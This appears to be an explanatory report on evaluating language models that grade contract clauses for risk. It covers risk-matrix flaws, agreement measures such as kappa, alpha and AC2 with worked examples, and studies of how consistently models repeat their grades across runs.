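Krisper lists 24 problems with risk matrices, from the choice of factors to the final decision. Several arise when scores are combined. A small change near a threshold can double the product, and the scores no longer show how uncertain the original estimates were. One example compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-level scales, the car scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the plane 4 × 1 = 4, although the plane leaks more oil over a year. Krisper gives the annual totals as about 100 litres for the car and 200 for the plane, but half a litre a week is only 26 litres a year, so the matrix is even further off than the example claims.

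Krisper proposes replacing the levels with estimates of real quantities, expressed as ranges or probability distributions. Lawyers don't have data for this for most clauses, but rough ranges can be enough. If a lawyer puts the large loss in the example at $400,000 to $800,000 and its chance at 2% to 10%, the expected loss is between $8,000 and $80,000, and even the low end is above the other problem's $4,750.

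Expected loss alone also leaves out how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, which is an objection Wall raises against matrices. For a small company that could not survive losing $600,000, an expected loss of $30,000 understates the risk.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts most of Cox's points but thinks they miss the tool's purpose. Talbot, a practitioner who promotes his own risk software, argues that a matrix helps workshop participants discuss risks, stay on track and focus on the highest priorities. He says its numbers give only a relative order, and that it hardly matters whether a risk ranks third or fourth. He thinks most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix without clearly defining the risk and separately weighing the costs and benefits of treating it.

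That defence is fair when people discuss a matrix in a meeting. It is weaker when a model fills in both grades and sends the contract to someone's queue, because nobody discusses the grades and the decision rests on the score alone. It also doesn't cover the $1,000,000 contract, where the two risks fall in different colours and get different treatment. Talbot is also wrong that adding and multiplying the levels give the same priorities. Adding ranks the pair (5, 1) above (3, 2), but multiplying ranks it below.

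Experiments offer limited evidence that matrices help people compare risks. Sutherland and colleagues ran two randomised studies with 2,699 British adults, who answered questions about flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.60 out of 18 on questions that asked them to compare risks, and people who read a short text averaged 7.21, a difference too small to rule out chance. In the second, the researchers told everyone that each level was five times the one below. People who saw levels labelled 1 to 5 averaged 7.61, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.39. The participants were not lawyers, but the result suggests that a legal matrix should print the percentages or sums of money on its axes.

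### Taking the worst grade

Narayanan and Singh, who had models grade AI-drafted clauses on nine dimensions, reject averaging and use what they call the Max Severity Principle. In their notation, a clause *x* gets the final grade

R(x) = max s_d(x),

where s_d(x) is its severity grade on dimension *d*, and the maximum covers all nine dimensions and any separate indicators of critical failure. A clause with eight 1s and one 5 averages 1.4, which rounds to "production-ready" on their scale. Under their rule it gets a 5.

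The argument for using the worst grade as the overall score is strong when one defect is enough to make a clause unacceptable. Good grammar doesn't make up for an unlawful waiver, and Narayanan and Singh found that the models did best on qualities such as form and structure, which would make an average look safer. But they don't report averaged scores or test which rule better matches lawyers' decisions. Since drafting quality is one of the nine dimensions, the rule also works only if a 4 for clumsy drafting is as serious as a 4 for legal soundness.

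The rule is also very sensitive to mistakes. Suppose that a clause is sound on all nine dimensions, and that the grader has a 10% chance of wrongly giving a high grade on each, independently of the others. The chance of no false alarm is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so 61% of sound clauses get at least one high grade and are flagged. If 100 of 1,000 clauses are defective and the grader catches them all, it also flags about 551 of the 900 sound ones, so only 15% of the flagged clauses are defective.

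With three dimensions instead of nine, the share of sound clauses flagged falls to 27%. It also falls if the errors tend to occur together, as they may when one model grades every dimension in a single answer, and it would be 10% if all nine errors always coincided. A whole contract with forty sound clauses, each graded on three dimensions, gets 120 grades. Even with a 1% chance of a false alarm on each grade, 70% of such contracts would get at least one high grade.

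Averaging avoids these false alarms, but it also hides real problems. Eight 1s and a 5 average 1.4 whether the 5 is a mistake or a fatal defect. A better compromise is to keep the worst grade as the score but have a second grader check it. If the second grader makes the same mistake 10% of the time, independently of the first, false alarms remain on 1% of dimensions and 8.6% of sound clauses. Asking the same model again may not reduce false alarms this much, because it can repeat its own misreading.

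### Reporting the grades separately

A team can also keep the grades separate and attach actions to them directly. A lawyer can see from the business customer's grades of 2, 4 and 1 that the clause is probably enforceable, very costly and still easy to redraft, so the time to negotiate is now. After signature, remediability becomes 2 and the customer has lost most of its bargaining power, but the worst grade is still 4 and the average rises only from 2.3 to 2.7.

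If the team needs a queue, it can sort clauses by exposure and use validity or remediability to break ties. This avoids arithmetic on the levels, but someone has to decide which dimension comes first, and a small difference in exposure will then outweigh any difference in the other dimensions.

Separate grades also make errors easier to find. Suppose a model grades a clause 4 for validity and 2 for exposure, while a lawyer grades it 2 for validity and 4 for exposure. Both pairs of grades have a product of 8, an average of 3 and a worst grade of 4. Any of these combined scores would show perfect agreement, even though the model and the lawyer disagree on both dimensions.

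## How is agreement between graders measured?

Combined scores can hide disagreement, so a legal team should compare its graders on one dimension at a time. Suppose a lawyer and a model each grade the same 100 invented clauses as low, medium or high for liability exposure. The table shows the lawyer's grades in rows and the model's in columns. The 8 in the first row is the number of clauses that the lawyer graded low and the model graded medium.

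| Lawyer's grade | Model: low | Model: medium | Model: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| Medium | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| High | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 69 | 22 | 9 | 100 |

The two graders gave the same grade to 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 clauses, so their raw agreement is 75%. This is only five percentage points higher than the agreement from a grader that answered "low" every time, which would match the lawyer on 70 clauses but miss all ten high-risk ones. The model graded five of those ten high, four medium and one low.

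### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement to expect if both graders kept their totals but handed out the grades at random:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the expected agreement. The lawyer grades 70% of clauses low and the model grades 69% low, so by chance both would grade 0.70 × 0.69 = 48.3% of them low. The same calculation gives 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% for medium and 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% for high. The expected agreement is the sum, 0.536, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.46. This means the observed agreement is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the grader that always grades clauses low, expected agreement is 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is 0.

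*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends also calculating kappa for each risk level by merging the other two. Kappa is 0.55 for low, 0.48 for high and 0.34 for medium, so the rubric's description of "medium" is the first thing to rewrite. When clauses are classified only as high-risk or not, raw agreement is 91%, even though the model misses half of the high-risk clauses.

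Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge by kappa matched the reference label 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51, which implies that about 69% agreement was expected by chance. For the same reason, Uber's figure of 91% accuracy for its contract tool means little without knowing how often each answer was correct. If the same answer was correct for 91% of the decisions, a tool that always gave that answer would be just as accurate.

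### Giving large errors more weight

Cohen's kappa treats a clause graded medium instead of low as seriously as one graded high instead of low. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement its own penalty. With the usual quadratic weights, the formulas are:

w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij)

In these formulas, i and j are the positions of the two grades on the scale, k is the number of levels, o_ij is the observed share of clauses with that pair of grades, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. On a three-level scale, a gap of one level has a weight of 0.25 and a gap of two has a weight of 1.

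In the table, the grades differ by one level on 22 clauses and by two levels on three. The observed disagreement is (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 100 = 0.085. By chance, the grades would differ by one level on 33.2% of clauses and by two levels on 13.2%, so the expected disagreement is 0.332 × 0.25 + 0.132 × 1 = 0.215. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.085/0.215 = 0.60.

The score is higher than the 0.46 calculated from the same grades because most of the errors are small. Linear weights, which give a one-level gap half the full penalty, produce 0.53, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the study names its weights.

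*ValueBlindBench* (2026), a test of models that grade investment reasoning from 1 to 5, uses quadratic weights to treat a 4 and a 5 as closer to agreement than a 1 and a 5. This is reasonable, but it assumes distances between grades that the scale doesn't define. If a team sends only high-risk clauses to a senior lawyer, grading a high-risk clause medium is just as bad as grading it low. The weights are also symmetric, so they penalize grading a dangerous clause low as much as grading a harmless one high, although the first mistake could cause a client a ruinous loss and the second wastes half an hour of a lawyer's time.

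### More than two graders

Cohen's kappa and its weighted version compare only two graders, and both need a grade from each of them on every clause. A firm may have five lawyers who each grade part of the sample. Krippendorff's alpha can handle this, because it accepts any number of graders and tolerates missing grades. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

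α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha pools everyone's grades before it calculates chance. The example has 200 grades, of which 139 are low, 42 medium and 19 high.

The ordinal version measures the distance between two levels by how many grades lie between them, counting half of the grades at each end:

δ_ck = (n_c + … + n_k) − (n_c + n_k) / 2

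Here n_c is the number of grades at level c. From low to medium, the distance is 139 + 42 − (139 + 42)/2 = 90.5. It is 30.5 from medium to high and 121 from low to high. Krippendorff's formula for the calculation is

α = 1 − (n − 1) × (Σ o_ck δ²_ck) / (Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck)

where n is the number of grades and each sum covers the pairs of different levels. With two graders, o_ck is the number of clauses that received one grade at each of the two levels, which is 16 for low and medium, six for medium and high, and three for low and high. The top of the fraction, including the n − 1, is 199 × (16 × 90.5² + 6 × 30.5² + 3 × 121²), or about 35.9 million. The bottom is 139 × 42 × 90.5² + 42 × 19 × 30.5² + 139 × 19 × 121², or about 87.2 million. Alpha is therefore 0.59. When a clause has more than two grades, its pairs are divided by the number of its grades minus one, and a clause with only one grade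 drops out.

Defining distance this way avoids assigning arbitrary numbers to the levels, but it has a drawback for legal work. Because low grades are so common, it penalizes confusing low with medium almost nine times as heavily as confusing medium with high. If the model had correctly graded the four high-risk clauses it called medium, it would have found nine of the ten high-risk clauses instead of five. Weighted kappa would have risen from 0.60 to 0.68, but ordinal alpha only from 0.59 to 0.61.

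A report also has to state which version of alpha it used. For one set of grades from four observers, Krippendorff gets 0.743 if all disagreements count equally, 0.815 with the ordinal distance and 0.849 if the levels are treated as evenly spaced. The ordinal version gives a higher result than counting all disagreements equally, both in this example and for the 100 clauses (0.59 against 0.46), although Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) say in *Rating Roulette* that it often gives a lower one.

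Haldar and Hockenmaier also compare alpha with accuracy. Human judges of MT-Bench answers had an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of 0.478. The two figures differ partly because alpha corrects for chance agreement, and partly because accuracy compares a judge with the majority vote, while alpha compares the judges with one another.

### When nearly every clause has the same grade

Suppose a model correctly grades 90% of high-risk clauses and 90% of all others. If 500 of 1,000 clauses are high-risk, raw agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.80. If only 50 are high-risk, raw agreement is still 90%, but kappa falls to 0.43 because the agreement expected by chance rises from 50% to 82%. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns of it when one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, but the decline is gradual, and kappa in this example is still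 0.79 at exactly 60%.

The lower kappa partly reflects a real drop in how reliable the model's flags are. In the balanced portfolio, 450 of the 500 clauses that the model flags are high-risk. In the safer one, only 45 of the 140 flagged clauses are. But a kappa from a folder of routine NDAs can't be compared with one from a folder of difficult supply contracts, even if the same model graded both.

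Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, report an extreme case of high raw agreement with a low kappa, from a different legal grading task. They used a language model to split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law then graded the results for 28 issues from 1 to 5. On the form of the summaries, the experts gave the same grade 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11, meaning they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

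The two experts' average grades were 4.86 and 4.93, and their observed agreement across the 28 summaries was 0.786. Only one set of grades fits these figures. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5. Of the other six, four got a 4 from the first expert and a 5 from the second, and two got a 5 from the first and a 4 from the second. The agreement expected by chance is therefore (24/28 × 26/28) + (4/28 × 2/28) = 0.806, slightly higher than the observed agreement.

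Piccioli and colleagues consider kappa uninformative on its own in this situation, and a value of −0.11 certainly doesn't show that the experts generally disagreed about the summaries. But kappa does reflect a disagreement that the 78.6% hides. Six summaries got a 4 from one expert, and none got a 4 from both. If a 4 meant "send this to a lawyer", the two would never have sent the same summary, although six cases are too few to say much about the experts. Their grades for how broadly the model had framed each issue were more spread out. Exact agreement on those grades was lower, at 64.3%, but weighted kappa was 0.48.

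If both graders use the same single grade for every item, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because its formula divides zero by zero. Piccioli and colleagues leave kappa blank in that case. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed on all 14 models, which a reader could easily mistake for a complete failure to agree.

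### Gwet's AC2

Many researchers respond to the paradox by switching to Gwet's AC2, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed to stay stable when one level dominates. Its form resembles kappa's:

AC2 = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e = T / (k(k − 1)) × Σ π_q (1 − π_q)

Here p_a is the weighted agreement, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement, or 0.915 for the 100 clauses. The term π_q is the average share of grades that the two graders put at level q, and T is the sum of the agreement weights for every cell of the table. *PrivDev* (2026) gives quadratic weights, which on a three-level scale are 1 for a match, 0.75 for a gap of one level and 0 for a gap of two. T is therefore 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 6. The average shares are 0.695, 0.21 and 0.095, so p_e is 0.464 and AC2 is (0.915 − 0.464) / (1 − 0.464) = 0.84.

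As the share of grades at one level approaches 100%, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, while AC2's falls towards 0. AC2 therefore stays high when nearly all the grades are the same. AC2 was 0.98 for the summaries in Piccioli and colleagues' study. *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemistry explanations, uses AC2 to compare model and expert grades because those grades cluster near the top of a five-point scale.

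That stability makes AC2 unsafe as the only test of a clause grader. The grader that rates every clause "low" gets an AC2 of 0.80, almost as high as the model's 0.84. A legal team that required only an AC2 of at least 0.75 would approve this grader, even though it never flags anything. *PrivDev* uses AC2 together with raw agreement and AC1, the unweighted version of AC2, to decide whether its labels are reliable enough. For the grader that always chooses "low", raw agreement is only 70% and AC1 is 0.65.

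Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, show how far the measures can differ. Their model screened 8,277 research abstracts, of which a human had selected 34. It agreed with the human 86.4% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.843 and a kappa of 0.045. The model found 31 of the 34 relevant abstracts, but it selected about 1,150 in all, so fewer than 3% of its selections were right. These counts are more useful than either coefficient. Rejecting every abstract would have produced a higher AC1, 0.996, and the low kappa makes the tool look worthless, although it would cut a person's reading by about 86% while missing three relevant papers.

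AC2 is a good choice for measuring how far apart grades tend to be when graders use mostly one level. If the goal is to test whether a model can pick out the rare bad clause, AC2 needs to be reported with the share of bad clauses that the model found.

### Correlation and severity bias

Correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together, not whether they match. Suppose a lawyer grades 100 clauses on a five-level scale and puts 25 at each level from 1 to 4, and a model grades every clause exactly one level higher. The correlation is 1, although the two never give the same grade. Cohen's kappa is −0.23. The shift lowers quadratic weighted kappa, but only to 0.71, because every error is small.

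Severity bias is a tendency to grade higher or lower than the reference across many clauses. It matters whenever a grade triggers an action. If clauses graded 4 or 5 go to the general counsel, a model that grades too high might send 50 clauses when the lawyer would have sent 25. Once a team notices a consistent bias, it is easier to correct than random error, both in individual grades and in portfolio totals.

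The simplest check is to count the clauses that the model grades above and below the lawyer's grade. Here the counts are 100 and 0. In the table of 100 clauses, they are 12 and 13, so the model's errors almost cancel out. A method by the statistician Elisabeth Svensson expresses such a shift on a scale from −1 to 1 without assigning numbers to the levels. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, recommend it when two graders use an ordinal scale. They also point out that alpha doesn't separate systematic bias from random disagreement.

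The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numeric grades, such as a risk score from 0 to 100 or the average of several runs. *ValueBlindBench* has to round the average of three runs to the nearest level before it can compute kappa, which loses detail that an ICC would keep. The ICC has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues list the choices that distinguish them, including whether the same graders see every item and whether the result should describe one grader or the average of several.

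Two of these choices could mislead a reader of a model's test results. The first is between consistency and absolute agreement. An ICC for consistency ignores a constant shift, so the model that grades everything one level too high scores 1, while its ICC for absolute agreement is about 0.72. The second is between a single grader and an average. If the levels in the 100-clause table are numbered 1 to 3, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.61 for a single grader and 0.76 for the average of the lawyer's and the model's grades. A vendor could truthfully report 0.76, but that figure applies only if a lawyer also grades every clause and the two grades are averaged.

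### Words such as "substantial"

Studies often describe kappa values in words, usually with a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* also reports a stricter scale by McHugh, on which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate. The clause grader's kappa of 0.46 is therefore moderate on Landis and Koch's scale and weak on McHugh's. Its weighted kappa, 0.605 before rounding, falls between Landis and Koch's moderate and substantial ranges.

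The Landis and Koch label can also change with the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports one pair of clinicians whose diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 (moderate) and an AC1 of 0.757 (substantial). Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply these labels to AC1. They add that no coefficient is directly connected to practical usefulness, and that a level of agreement can be sufficient in one setting but not in another. For example, a kappa of 0.60 might be enough to decide which contracts a lawyer reads first, but too low to decide which contracts can skip review.

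### How much a small sample can show

A coefficient from 100 clauses is an estimate, and another 100 clauses from the same source would give a different one. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. The intervals below use the standard large-sample formulas. The second column assumes the same proportions in a sample half the size.

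| Measure | 100 clauses | 50 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.23 to 0.70 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa, 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.85 |

With 50 clauses, the interval for weighted kappa runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. The share of high-risk clauses found is even less certain because it is based on ten clauses. Finding five of the ten is compatible with a true rate from about 24% to 76%.

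Kappa is even harder to estimate precisely when most grades are the same. In *Development, inter-rater reliability and feasibility of a checklist to assess implementation (Ch-IMP)*, two raters applied a checklist to 27 research reviews. On one item they agreed 89% of the time and had a kappa of 0.46, the same as the clause grader's, but the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.89. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan* omitted kappa on the grounds that a value based on 36 mostly similar ratings was more likely to mislead than inform. Reporting kappa with its interval would have given readers the same warning without withholding the result.

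Gwet proposed accounting for a coefficient's uncertainty before choosing a label for the level of agreement. *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* describes the method as choosing the label that the coefficient supports with 95% confidence. This method changes the label for the clause grader's kappa of 0.46 from moderate to fair.

Even these intervals are too narrow if many of the clauses come from the same contracts, because a model that misreads one company's template will probably misread it every time. Piccioli and colleagues had a similar problem when measuring how well their model extracted issues and citations. They drew whole judgments at random from their sample, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this 10,000 times. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A legal team can do the same with whole contracts.

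### Which measure to use

The table gives each measure's result for the 100 clauses, first for the model and then for a grader that always answers "low".

| Question about the grader | Measure | Model | Always "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it match the lawyer? | Raw agreement | 75% | 70% |
| How much better than chance is that? | Cohen's kappa | 0.46 | 0 |
| How good is it if large errors count more? | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.60 | 0 |
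| How well do several graders agree, with some grades missing? | Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha | 0.59 | −0.17 |
| How close are the grades when one level dominates? | Gwet's AC2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| How closely do numerical scores match? | ICC for absolute agreement, single grader | 0.61 | 0 |
| Does it grade too high or too low? | Clauses graded above and below the lawyer's grade | 12 and 13 | 0 and 30 |
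| Does it find the dangerous clauses? | Share of high-risk clauses graded high | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

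## Does a model give the same clause the same grade every time?

A model usually gives the same clause the same grade every time. The exceptions tend to be borderline clauses, where the grade determines who reads the contract. The weighted kappa of 0.60 between a lawyer and a model comes from one run of the model, and a second run on the same 100 clauses could produce a different figure.

No experiment seems to have measured run-to-run consistency for contract risk grades. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) repeats questions about contracts, but the text can usually settle them, such as whether a party may make copies. The more useful evidence comes from studies using court cases, bar-exam essays and regulatory documents.

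### Where the variation comes from

A model's probabilities for the next token start as raw scores, z, which the software converts using a setting called the temperature, T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the next token has a 60% chance of being "high" and a 40% chance of being "medium" at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these chances to 69% and 31%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token instead, and the grade should be "high" every time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) adds the qualification "at least theoretically".

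The software makes this random choice at every token, including those before the grade. Once a model has written that "engage" in an NDA means "hire", a red grade may be almost certain, so a random choice in the first sentence of its answer can determine the grade.

Some variation remains at temperature 0 because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

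Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, isolated this effect on one server. Eight senders submitted 70 prompts at the same time to Gemma 4 31B, a model anyone can download. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, all 350 outputs matched those from a run that handled one request at a time. Without it, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the final label on five. The software made the run 18% longer and worked only within one type of chip. When the same prompts ran on another type, 30 of 650 labels changed.

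*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Jev, a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five passes through the same chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5.

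Many current models don't offer a working temperature setting. Suzuki tested 14 commercial deployments, each a model reached through a particular service. Eight rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted the setting but ignored it.

### Cases that divided the judges

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ran an early test on legal questions in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise it. The researchers then asked three models 20 times each, at temperature 0, which party should win each case. They counted a question as unstable for a model if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

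| Model | Unstable questions, of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% |

A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments or interests. In one free-speech case, the law required a restriction on advertising to be no more extensive than necessary. Some runs concluded that the restriction met this standard and upheld it, while the others struck it down. A lawyer who checked a single run for errors would therefore find none, and would have no sign that another run had reached the opposite conclusion.

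Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice as many as expected by chance. A legal team that switches models can't assume the new one will be unstable on the same clauses as the old one.

The more stable model wasn't more accurate either. Claude 3.5 was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but it agreed with the court's decision 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o. The judges had split on every case, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate the models would be on easier legal work.

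### Results from 2026

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares models with human examiners on Thai bar-exam essays, but it also tests whether three models repeat their own scores. Each model graded 15 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 10, at temperature 0 and with a different seed each time. A seed is a number that fixes the software's random choices, so changing it should make no difference at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. The standard deviation of an answer's three scores averaged 0.00, 0.25 and 0.39 points respectively. Fifteen answers are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same score.

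*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 12 older models on 534 items. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts, mostly on whether a chatbot's answer was harmful or otherwise undesirable. Each model was run five times at temperature 0 with each of three prompts. The lowest agreement between runs for any pairing of model and prompt was 95.54%.

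In October 2026, Suzuki tested 14 commercial deployments of newer models on a task closer to contract review. The models read public documents about blood glucose meters and decided whether they met a requirement from US regulators. Each answer had a label ("satisfied", "not satisfied" or "cannot determine"), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki sent each deployment 70 prompts five times on each of two days, and 12 of the 14 deployments changed at least one label. The table shows the first day's results for six models, each reached through its developer's service.

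| Model | Prompts with a changed label, of 70 | Prompts with a changed cited passage, of 70 | Chance that two runs give different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 11 | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 11 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 23 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 42 | 9.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 20 | 10.3% |

One requirement called for a study with at least two glucose meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot determine" three times. The "satisfied" and "not satisfied" answers cited different studies in the same document. Two runs could likewise grade an indemnity differently because they relied on different clauses, and they may rely on different clauses even when their grades match.

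A zero in the table is weak evidence of stability, because five identical answers are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 45% that any one run would differ. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but its label for one prompt changed between the first day and the second, which testing on a single day would have missed.

Reducing reasoning usually made the labels less consistent. Suzuki retested eight deployments with reasoning at the lowest documented setting, and the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna, it rose from 14 to 42.

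### Why the figures are so far apart

The difficulty of the questions explains much of the range. Both of the older-model experiments tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model gave the same judgment at least 95% of the time when grading chatbot answers, but gave inconsistent answers on more than 40% of the split appeals. A model will therefore look more consistent on easy clauses than on contested ones.

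Inconsistency is also more likely to show up when a question is run more times. If a model gives its less common answer 2% of the time, two runs will differ about 4% of the time, but 20 runs will include both answers about 33% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures would have been lower with five runs per question.

Haldar and Hockenmaier show how much self-agreement depends on the task and the model. They ran three downloadable models three times each, with random sampling on, and calculated alpha across each model's runs.

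| Model | Is this summary consistent with its source? | Which chatbot answer is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the second task, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. The models also graded summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were good at repeating their grades for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models were poor at repeating their grades for fluency. So a model that grades liability exposure consistently may still grade remediability inconsistently.

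The chatbot comparisons came from MT-Bench. *Reliability without Validity* also used MT-Bench to test repeatability, and found an alpha of 0.958 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model from the same family as the one that scored 0.56. So neither the benchmark nor the model family alone can explain the low figures. Differences in sampling settings and prompts are more likely causes.

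Scales with more points leave more room for small changes between runs. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 geometry exams four times, using 28 yes-or-no criteria. For 94.7% of the exams, all four runs agreed on whether the student had passed, but two runs gave the same total out of 40 only 67.5% of the time. The choice of measure can hide these changes. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.977 for the average of a GPT model's three runs, although its average exact agreement was only 0.361.

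A newer model can be less consistent than an older one. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed its label on 13 of Suzuki's prompts, while the older Haiku 4.5 changed its label on four. The difference is probably due in part to temperature, since only Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0.

Totals can also stay steady while individual grades change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran a comparison of two closely matched chatbots without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one percentage point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A dashboard could likewise show 12% of a company's clauses as red every week, but list different clauses each time. If each of a contract's forty clauses independently has a 95% chance of keeping its grade, the chance that all forty keep theirs is 13%.

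### What repeated runs can repair

Suppose each run grades a clause "high" with a probability of 0.6 and "medium" otherwise, independently of the other runs. Two runs agree if both say "high" (0.36) or both say "medium" (0.16), so they agree 52% of the time. A majority of five runs says "high" with a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

or 68%. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because a second vote of five runs would agree with the first only 57% of the time.

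| Chance of "high" on one run | Two single runs agree | Majority of five says "high" | Two such majorities agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 68% | 57% |
| 75% | 63% | 90% | 81% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% | 98% |

Voting helps most when the model usually, but not always, gives a clause the same grade. For the clause graded "high" in 60% of runs, it would take about 65 runs for the majority grade to be "high" 95% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which had a model compare pairs of answers, found that it took 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability.

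A legal team may do better to involve a lawyer whenever repeated runs disagree on a clause's grade. Suppose a clause needs review, but each run has a 40% chance of grading it green. A majority vote of five runs would still pass it 32% of the time, while a rule that requires five greens would pass it only 1% of the time. Lawyers would also have to read more sound clauses under that rule, since a clause that gets a green on 90% of runs would pass all five only 59% of the time.

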